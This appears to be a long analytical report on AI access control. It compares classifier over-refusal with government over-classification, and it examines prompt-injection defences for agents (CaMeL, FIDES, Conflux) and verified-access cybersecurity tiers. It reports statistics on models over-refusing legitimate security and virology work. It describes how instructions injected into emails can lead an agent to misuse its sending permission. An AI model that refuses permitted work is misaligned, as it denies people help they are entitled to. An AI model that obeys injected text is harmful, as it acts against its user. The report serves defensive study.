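Developers make similar choices when they decide what a model should refuse. A few employees write a policy, which resembles a classification guide. An automated classifier then applies the policy to millions of conversations, much as the government's derivative classifiers apply a guide to documents. Over-blocking is easier to measure than over-classification because a tester can send harmless questions and count the refusals. But the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

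*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic had built mainly to block questions about chemical and biological weapons. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase too small to rule out chance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

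These rates are low partly because few people ask about virology. If one conversation in 2,000 were a legitimate question about dangerous viruses, a classifier that blocked every such question would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. A virologist would find the model useless for her work, though the average user would hardly notice. A tester needs a sample of biologists' questions to measure over-blocking in biology.

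Over-refusal rates are much higher in tests that concentrate on sensitive subjects. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test from the data company Scale AI, used 500 dangerous requests about weapons, terrorism and other crimes, and a harmless version of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest over-refusal score, 21.8 out of 100, but a fairly low risk score of 14.1 on the dangerous requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 for over-refusal and 66.3 for risk. Newer models have replaced both, and the scores combine biology with the other subjects, but they show how differently two companies can balance over-refusal against risk.

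Security work has a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against attack. Models refused requests containing words that sounded like hacking 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware. Models refused more often when users said they had permission to do the work. That may be sensible, since anyone can claim permission, but it means that explaining honestly can make a defender whose identity hasn't been checked more likely to be refused.

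Some over-blocking is deliberate. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos models. Its safeguards diverted some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might also be diverted, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

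### How far over-blocking resembles over-classification

A citizen may never learn that a classified report exists, but a user generally knows when a model has refused and can complain, rephrase the question or try another company's model. The user may not notice, however, if the service sends the question to a weaker model without announcing the switch.

Developers can also correct mistakes faster than governments can. A government label can stay on a document for 25 years or more, and someone usually has to read the document to remove it. A developer that finds its classifier too strict can change the threshold for every user in a day. Frustrated customers leave, which gives the developer a commercial reason to make the change, so its c is not zero.

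That pressure is weakest where over-blocking probably does the most harm. Virologists bring in a tiny part of a large developer's revenue, while an epidemic traced to its model could destroy the company. In virology, the developer's incentives look much like those of an official deciding whether to classify a document. Programmes that give vetted users fuller access help some of the people affected, but the developer also decides who qualifies.

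The government's system has outside checks that AI developers lack. The Information Security Oversight Office inspects agencies and supports a separate panel that hears appeals from people who want a document released. The panel has released most of the documents it has ruled on, at least in part. This shows that reviewers often disagree with agencies' decisions, but not that most secrets are unnecessary, since people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case. A virologist whose questions are blocked can appeal only to the company that blocked them. An outside panel could review a sample of refusals in biology and security each year and publish the error rate, without needing to see how the classifier works.

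### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with sensitive knowledge that their own models had produced. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

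Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes attacks that a model found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to have published attacks when nobody relied on the target and withheld them when many people did. That rule is narrower and more sensible than treating all code-breaking as secret.

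The National Security Agency wanted to go further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government had asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had agreed. In a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

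The same sources said the NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, demand a first look at significant findings, and limit what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

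The legal basis for such rules is uncertain. Cryptography has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, and the executive order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. The NSA has relied on cooperation before. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. A clearance requirement would be much stricter, and governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, according to The Jerusalem Post.

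Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. The joint statement cites her argument.

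The companies' account supports her second point. If two of them found weaknesses separately within months, a third could well do the same, just as Hansen followed Morland. Pausing work at three American companies would not stop a capable team elsewhere, but it would leave less for a spy to steal. Theft was the danger that worried the officials, and Goldwasser's argument does not really address it.

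Compartments can protect the written findings, which are ordinary documents that a company can restrict to a short list of people. But the model that found the weaknesses can probably find them again for anyone allowed to ask it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore said they were also tightening security around their most capable models and adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. Those safeguards will have to distinguish attackers from cryptographers testing their own designs, so they will probably block some legitimate requests.

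Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was in the Progressive case. A delay now gives organizations time to replace vulnerable encryption, whereas the similar six-month delay in 1979 gave nobody a defence against the hydrogen bomb. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. The case for keeping the findings secret should weaken as other organizations do the same. Someone outside the companies and the NSA ought to check whether the restrictions are still needed.

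## Capability tokens and the authority of AI agents

The systems described so far decide on access by checking who is asking. They compare a file's label, or its list of permitted users, with the identity of the person behind the request. A capability token replaces that check. Any program that holds the token can use the object it names, in the way the token allows. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text that language models process.)

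Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" for this kind of token in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such machines. In their design for a shared computer, each program ran with a list of tokens that only the operating system could edit. One token might let the program read a block of memory, and another might let it read and write a second block. The program referred to an object by its position on the list, so it could not even request an object that was not listed.

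*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares access lists with capability tokens using a table that has a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access list is one column, stored with the file, and a list of tokens is one row, stored with the program. Both can record the same permissions, but they behave differently. Under access lists, a program has to name the file it wants, and that name can come from someone who has no right to the file. A token both names the file and grants permission to use it, so anyone who supplies the name this way also supplies the permission.

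Access lists also usually name people rather than programs, because administrators could not keep up with every program that starts and stops. So the Trojan horse in Ana's word processor could read whatever she could. With tokens, the word processor could hold one for the document she is editing but none for the list of broken codes, and the Trojan horse could not read that list.

### The confused deputy

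Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The story involves a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded which language features people used in a file named STAT, in the same directory.
2. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX.
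3. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
4. One user gave the name of BILL, a file in SYSX that held the company's billing records.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler held authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The compiler was not a Trojan horse, because nobody had tampered with it.

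The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and at Hardy's last count the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

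In a token system, Tymshare gives the compiler a token for STAT when installing it, and each user who wants debugging output passes the compiler another token for the output file. A user who has no token for BILL cannot pass one, and typing the file's name has no effect. Dennis and Van Horn had already designed a call of this kind, in which a shared procedure ran with its own list plus one token from the caller. The compiler's programmers still have to use each token for its proper purpose, because no access rule would stop them from sending the debugging output to STAT by mistake.

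### Weakening, delegating and revoking tokens

A program can pass on less authority than it has. In the 1966 design, a programmer testing new code could start it with an empty list of tokens, copy in only those it needed, and reduce read-and-write permission to read-only, so that a bug could do very little damage.

Taking access back is harder, because in the systems that Miller and colleagues describe, nobody else can remove a token from a program's list. Suppose Ana's program lends Ben's program the supply schedule for a week. Ana's program creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the schedule, and gives Ben's program a token for the forwarder only. It keeps a second token that can switch the forwarder off. After the forwarder is switched off, Ben's program still has its token, but neither that token nor any copy passed to Chloe's program gives access to the schedule.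 Redell described this method in 1974.

Critics nevertheless kept claiming that capability systems could neither revoke access nor confine information. Boebert published the most influential argument about confinement in 1984. It concerns a machine that hands out tokens according to the Bell-LaPadula rules. A low program holds a token for writing to a low file, and a high program may read that file. The low program copies its token into the file, and the high program reads the token from the file. The high program can now read a secret and write it to the low file, which breaks the star property.

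Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if tokens can travel wherever data can. Most real capability systems distinguish tokens from data and have separate permissions for moving each. If programs have no permission to move tokens between levels, the high program can read the low file's data but cannot obtain the write token. A program can also send a token only to a program it can already reach, so two unconnected groups cannot start exchanging tokens. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the mistaken proofs to analyses that covered only how a system arranges access rights. Such an analysis misses that a forwarder can change the effect of Ben's token without moving it.

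The reply is convincing for systems that keep tokens and data apart. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds where a system can't distinguish a token from ordinary data, as when the token is a string of bits like a password. Their reply also doesn't address covert channels. A high program without a write token can still signal to a low one by keeping a shared printer busy.

KeyKOS, a system that Hardy worked on, built even its directories on tokens. It confined programs with "factories", which created new copies of a protected program. Karger, one of the testers who had broken into Multics, wrote in 1988 that capability systems had a "fundamental inability" to solve the confinement problem, but acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS had solved it. Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because tokens replaced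 several older mechanisms.

The strongest evidence comes from seL4, a more recent kernel (the core of an operating system). *seL4 Enforces Integrity* presents a machine-checked proof, valid for the kernel's C code, that programs cannot change data without authority to write it and cannot gain authority beyond a known limit. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* extends the proofs to the flow of secret information. With these proofs, seL4 comes close to the fully analyzed component that the Air Force's 1972 study called for. The *seL4 whitepaper* notes that the guarantees depend on correct configuration, so an administrator can still undo them by handing out the wrong tokens.

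### AI agents as deputies

An AI agent is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds authority from its user, such as permission to read mail and make payments, and it works on text from other people. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions for the agent in an email or web page it will read. The compiler at least kept the file name it received separate from its own code, but a language model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, and nothing reliably stops it from following the instructions in the email.

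Tokens can limit the damage, because an agent that only has to summarize mail does not need a token for sending it. But if a user asks the agent to summarize her mail and send the summary to her manager, it needs tokens for both reading and sending. An injected instruction might then get the agent to misuse the sending token, which it rightly holds, to send something else to someone else.

The tokens also need to stay outside the model, because an access key written into the prompt is text that the model can copy into a message. Boebert's argument holds in that case.

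Whether the agent should send a message therefore depends on what influenced it. Bell-LaPadula labels don't help with this, because they protect secrecy and let a low program alter a high file. The Tymshare user could have destroyed the billing records without breaking the star property. Biba, who also worked at MITRE, wrote rules for integrity, meaning protection against improper changes, in a 1977 report. In the version that matters here, a subject's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. When subject s reads object o,

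int(s) becomes the lower of int(s) and int(o),

and s may alter an object only if int(s) is at least as high as the object's level. This low-water mark is the counterpart of ADEPT-50's high-water mark. An agent that had read a stranger's email could no longer make payments, whatever the email said.

The drawback is also familiar. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, so an agent under this rule could soon do very little. Two designs from 2025 reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions.

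### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, uses two language models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The plan has three steps: read the chat, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the meeting time there. The privileged model writes all three steps before anything reads the chat, so nobody in the chat can add a fourth step. Someone could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address.

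CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A strict policy would refuse to send anything to an address that came from the chat, which would block both the attack and the legitimate request.

CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its tags are closer to labels than to Hardy's tokens, because they describe a value and do not by themselves give anyone a right to use something.

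CaMeL requires no changes to the language model, so it suits companies that cannot retrain the models they use (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). However, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands compared CaMeL with an agent they had built with similar controls and found holes in CaMeL's defences. They also found that certain classes of task were possible only with less strict defences.

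Nikolaou and colleagues object to the timing of CaMeL's checks. If company rules require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan doesn't include that approval, CaMeL detects the problem only when it reaches the disconnection step, after running all the earlier ones. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks those paths before any tool runs. When a plan fails, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and can try again. Because of the simplification, CaMeLoT rejects some safe plans.

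### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES gives messages, tool results and the details of each tool call two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, as under Biba's rule. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

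Software outside the model checks these labels before each tool call. The first basic rule is that an action with consequences, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data. The second is that data may go only to people on its list of readers. A developer can relax the first rule for some details of an action, such as by allowing the text of a message to come from a web search as long as the choice of recipient does not.

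FIDES stores untrusted results in variables so that one email doesn't make the whole conversation untrusted. The planning model sees a variable's name and can pass its contents to a tool without reading them. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the possible answers.

Suppose a user wants any meeting request in her latest emails added to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns only yes or no, depending on whether they contain a request. If the answer is yes, it extracts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email could still create a false meeting, but the planning model receives only one bit from it, which is too little to contain new instructions.

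Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to slip in. They used GPT-4o for most tests and left out the restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. This fell to 20 when the model first discarded the tools it did not need for the task, which is a rough way of giving it fewer tokens. With label checks, no attack that broke the rules succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, but the two completed different percentages of the tasks when nobody was attacking, as the table shows.

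| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, but on average it still completed about two fifths fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Part of this loss was intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. In other cases GPT-4o mixed up the variables or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41, so current models would probably lose less.

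The security result is less impressive than a count of zero successful attacks suggests. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of data that AgentDojo's attacks used, but a company can't know in advance where attacks will come from. They also excluded some cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, including three against FIDES with checks, for reasons such as the rules permitting the action. The result shows that the software enforced its rules, but not that a company would choose the right labels and rules.

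FIDES also permits a leak that noninterference forbids. Someone who can see which tools an agent uses, and in what order, may learn something about the secret data that led to those choices. Preventing this would require blocking almost every outwardly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

### Conflux

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use the permissions an organization already has instead of a new set of labels. They describe their rule as a form of Biba's low-water mark that keeps track of individual people. An agent may act only if everyone whose information influenced the action has permission to take it. If u₁ to uₙ are those people and P(u) is the set of actions that u may take, the agent is limited to

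P(u₁) ∩ P(u₂) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ).

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status from Ben's report. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben have permission to update the record. Each additional person can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of work matters. If one job needs Ava's file and another needs Ben's, the agent should finish the first job before it opens Ben's file.

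Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that a defence needs information from outside the model. In two different cases, the user can make the same request and the model can read exactly the same words, but the author of a document it reads has permission for the requested action only in the first case. A deterministic defence that relies only on the request and on what the model sees must make the same decision both times, so it either blocks an authorized action in the first case or allows an unauthorized one in the second.

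This shows only that such a defence cannot be right in both cases. A defence that refuses everything does confine the agent, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge, but the agent then completes no tasks. Adding randomness wouldn't help, because the defence would allow the action with the same probability in both cases.

The argument also applies to chatbot filters. If a virologist and a stranger send the same question after the same conversation, a classifier that reads only the text has to treat them alike, however accurate it is.

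Conflux's guarantee depends on five assumptions. The most doubtful is that the system records everyone who influenced an action. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system lists her as the only author, it ignores the stranger's lack of permission. The guarantee covers only the kind of action, so an agent allowed to make payments could still pay the wrong amount.

Recording too many people as possible authors of a document can block legitimate tasks. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of keeping records in a simulation without a language model. Checking only the person who made the request let through all 48 unsafe cases. Counting everyone who might have written each document stopped all 48 but blocked 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. Counting only the actual authors stopped the unsafe cases and blocked no legitimate tasks, but it requires a reliable way to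 verify authorship. We still don't know how Conflux would perform in practice, because its AgentDojo runs only read data.

### What the model can still say

Tokens and labels on tool calls control what an agent does to files and services, but not the information contained in the model. When a user asks a model to explain a dangerous laboratory method, the model can answer without calling a tool, so there is no token to check.

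FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default, and Conflux's guarantee does not cover messages. A developer could extend FIDES's checks to replies. This would help protect documents the agent had read, because a reply based on a file would carry the file's label. It would not protect knowledge from training, because Costa and colleagues assume that the language model itself is public. If the model were labeled as restricted instead, hardly anyone would be allowed to use it, as with the joint model.

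A token also has to name an object. A developer can issue tokens for a collection of documents, or for a separate model trained on virology. But a token for a general model's weights, like a label on them, covers everything the model has learned. To issue a token for virology alone, the developer would first have to confine the model's knowledge of virology to a part of the network that software can identify and switch off.

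## Verified-access tiers for cyber-capable models

The argument behind Conflux implies that a filter that reads only the conversation must treat the virologist and the stranger alike. To tell them apart, a developer needs information from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed getting that information by verifying users, much as a government investigates people before granting them security clearances.

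Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. He uses the term "grey zone" for requests like this, whose harm depends on who asks and why. A model that answers all of them helps people who split a forbidden question into several ordinary ones, but refusing them leaves the vaccine researcher without an answer.

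Under his proposal, a developer and outside experts divide each subject into content categories by risk. For a dangerous pathogen, they might separately rate knowledge of how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and use the specialized equipment. Each category has its own verification requirement. In his example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system refuses grey-zone requests by default and shows the user which verification would unlock the answer. When the classification is uncertain, the system could answer but log the exchange for closer review.

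Wybitul estimated that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. He used a public dataset of a million conversations with Claude, grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "genet" or "neuro". The estimate is rough. It includes genetics and neuroscience unrelated to pathogens, but misses questions about viruses in conversations filed under homework. The dataset also covers only the free and Pro versions of the chatbot. As with over-blocking, an average over all users doesn't show how heavily the burden falls on biologists.

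The case for verification is strongest where models already refuse, because it only gives honest users another option. It is weaker for questions that models now answer, since people would have to prove who they are to keep access they already had. Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that ordinary research needs, and that classifiers will make mistakes. Linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Scientists in countries that don't issue the right certificates could lose access, so he suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

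A certificate is also better evidence of identity than of intent. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory who already had permission to work with anthrax.

Wybitul's paper was a proposal with no experiments. Within a year, AI companies were running something similar for cybersecurity.

### From Project Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

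In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the aim was to give defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. About 50 organizations took part at first, and Anthropic added 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

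Anthropic ran a second programme, the original Cyber Verification Program, for its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. It had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as free and open to applications from professionals whose legitimate work kept triggering the company's filters.

On October 6 Anthropic merged the two into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. By then Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because the count comes from a survey of only some partners. Nobody knows how many of these flaws the partners would have found without Mythos, and finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. In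 a post two days later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The three tiers

The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood on December 2. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, and a red team is a group that does this by imitating real attackers.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
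|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
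| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The difference between tiers is how much cybersecurity work the safeguards let through.

An individual who applies for Defense access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. The Red Team tier also requires evidence of skill and reputation. A testing firm can show that it recently received public credit for finding a flaw or holds a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm can instead show that it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and has a recent report or client reference. A company's own red team has to document the company's security programme and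 confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

For the Specialized tier, an organization must show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only the Defense tier. Existing members of Glasswing move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

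Applicant organizations must also attest that they have certain security controls, so the requirement depends heavily on their honesty. Defense users need multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The upper tiers require devices that the organization controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized users also need centrally managed logins and malware protection.

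The rules on API keys are among the more useful controls. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's program sends with each request to show that it has permission. Anyone who copies the string can use it, so it resembles the kind of capability token for which Boebert's argument does hold. Defense customers must currently replace their keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in that tier and require phishing-resistant authentication.

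The caps on users limit each organization's exposure. If there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that someone steals or misuses a given account, an organization with 25 users has a 12 percent chance of at least one such case a year, and one with 75 users has a 31 percent chance. But Anthropic's exposure depends on the total number of users across all organizations. If 200 organizations each had 25 users, Anthropic should expect about 25 cases a year among the 5,000 users.

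The rules forbid some requests in every tier, including those to destroy data or devices on a large scale, overload services to shut them down, cause physical damage, commit extortion or interfere in elections. They also forbid any request with "stated malicious intent", but this will catch only people who disclose their intent.

Anthropic keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse, and by default people review the conversations its software flags. Organizations already exempt from data retention can use the programme internally without leaving those records. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data on cloud systems they control. That would suit a bank that can't send its security records to another company, but an investigator might then need the cooperation of the organization under suspicion.

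Anthropic also considers where an organization works and whom it serves. In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic listed the risk that someone could compel an applicant to share its access, and promised more caution with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Multilevel security began as a way to give these kinds of customers access. Anthropic can reasonably worry that an intelligence contractor would use Mythos to attack someone, but the US government, which helps decide who gets the Specialized tier, has its own intelligence agencies.

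### Giving customers results instead of access

Approval covers only an organization's own code and systems, along with independent research such as looking for flaws under a company's bug bounty scheme. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model and review the results. The client receives only a finished product, such as a report.
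- In a constrained product, clients use software built on the model but can't give the model their own instructions or see its raw output.
- In an unconstrained product, clients may be able to write their own prompts or read the model's answers directly.

In October, Anthropic accepted applications for managed services but not for constrained products. By December it was also accepting them for constrained products limited to Defense work, provided that data retention was on. It still does not accept applications for unconstrained products. In October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days, and it now has the separate targets in the table.

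In a managed service, the firm's employee acts as the trusted subject. Like the analyst who cleans a report for release, she has only a few documents to check, and she knows what the client asked for.

Anthropic uses the same idea in Claude Security, its product for finding flaws in a customer's code. Mythos 5 has done the scanning since August. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair. Anthropic argues that this is much safer than direct access, because an attacker cannot steer the model towards writing an exploit.

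The exploit is sensitive, but so is the list of flaws, because it shows an attacker where to look. A repair does too, since comparing the old code with the new reveals what was wrong. This is the inference problem again. It matters little when customers scan their own private code. But anyone can copy open-source code, so the product's safety depends on checking that the customer is responsible for the code, or at least on making sure the maintainers hear about the flaws first.

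### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI was vetting security researchers before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. Axios reported in June that OpenAI's trusted-access programme let approved defenders use a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 to look for bugs and study malware. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced work, including some attacks.

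Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. For ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, filters screened cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Blue removed those filters, but the model itself still refused some requests, such as those to break into systems in active use. Daybreak Red added access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained specifically for security work.

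OpenAI tested all of these on a set of sensitive requests, including ones about getting around logins and combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Removing the filters barely changed the result, so most of the refusals on these requests came from the model's own training. OpenAI chose requests well beyond ordinary defensive work, so the figures don't show that Daybreak Blue is useless. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of the same model as GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol probably had much of the knowledge needed to complete the requests but refused.

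OpenAI gives each tier its own model, whereas Anthropic gives every tier the same models and varies the safeguards. OpenAI's approach looks more like the separate models that would satisfy Bell-LaPadula, except that those would be secure because the lower-tier model was never trained on the restricted material. OpenAI's lower-tier model probably was, so the arrangement is closer to filtering that material than to withholding it.

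Access restrictions can shut out defenders. When attackers struck Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff could not use frontier models to respond. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. It does so only for defenders who apply in time. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense access is slow for a company under attack, so organizations would do well to apply before they need access. Many hospital record systems let a doctor override a restriction in an emergency, with the decision reviewed later, and AI companies could try something similar for known organizations.

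### Sending requests to a weaker model

A developer can also have a less able model answer sensitive requests, as Anthropic did when it diverted high-risk requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. In Bell-LaPadula's terms, this is like moving the user to a session with a lower label. It has an advantage over filtering the stronger model's answer, because clever wording can't give Opus 4.8 an ability it doesn't have. An honest user whose request the system misjudges also still gets some help.

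Switching flagged requests to a weaker model fails when the safeguards miss a request, because the stronger model then answers it. The weaker model also has to be safe enough for the subject. Opus 4.8 had its own cyber safeguards, which the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed for approved users. An attacker can also learn from a sudden drop in quality which wording triggers the switch. Hiding the switch wouldn't entirely prevent that, and it would mislead honest users.

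### How the tiers compare with clearances

Neither company describes its programme in terms of multilevel security, so the matches below are an interpretation. These matches are based on Anthropic's programme because its rules are more detailed.

| Feature | Closest equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a tier | Clearance | Anthropic relies on identity documents, public evidence and employers' background checks, while governments investigate each person |
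| Biology safeguards that stay on in every cyber tier | Compartment | The model still contains the biology, and the safeguards only withhold it |
| A named team, described work and advance permission for tests | Need-to-know | Approval covers a kind of work instead of a particular target |
| Stored conversations and human review | Audit | Some organizations have an exemption |
| Managed services and constrained products | Reviewed release by a trusted subject | A firm outside Anthropic often does the reviewing |

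These tiers most closely match the compartments of multilevel security. An engineer with Specialized access, the highest tier, gets no extra help with virology. Under a single ranking of users by trustworthiness, the engineer would get that help too, which would be the same mistake as letting everyone with a Top Secret clearance read every Top Secret file.

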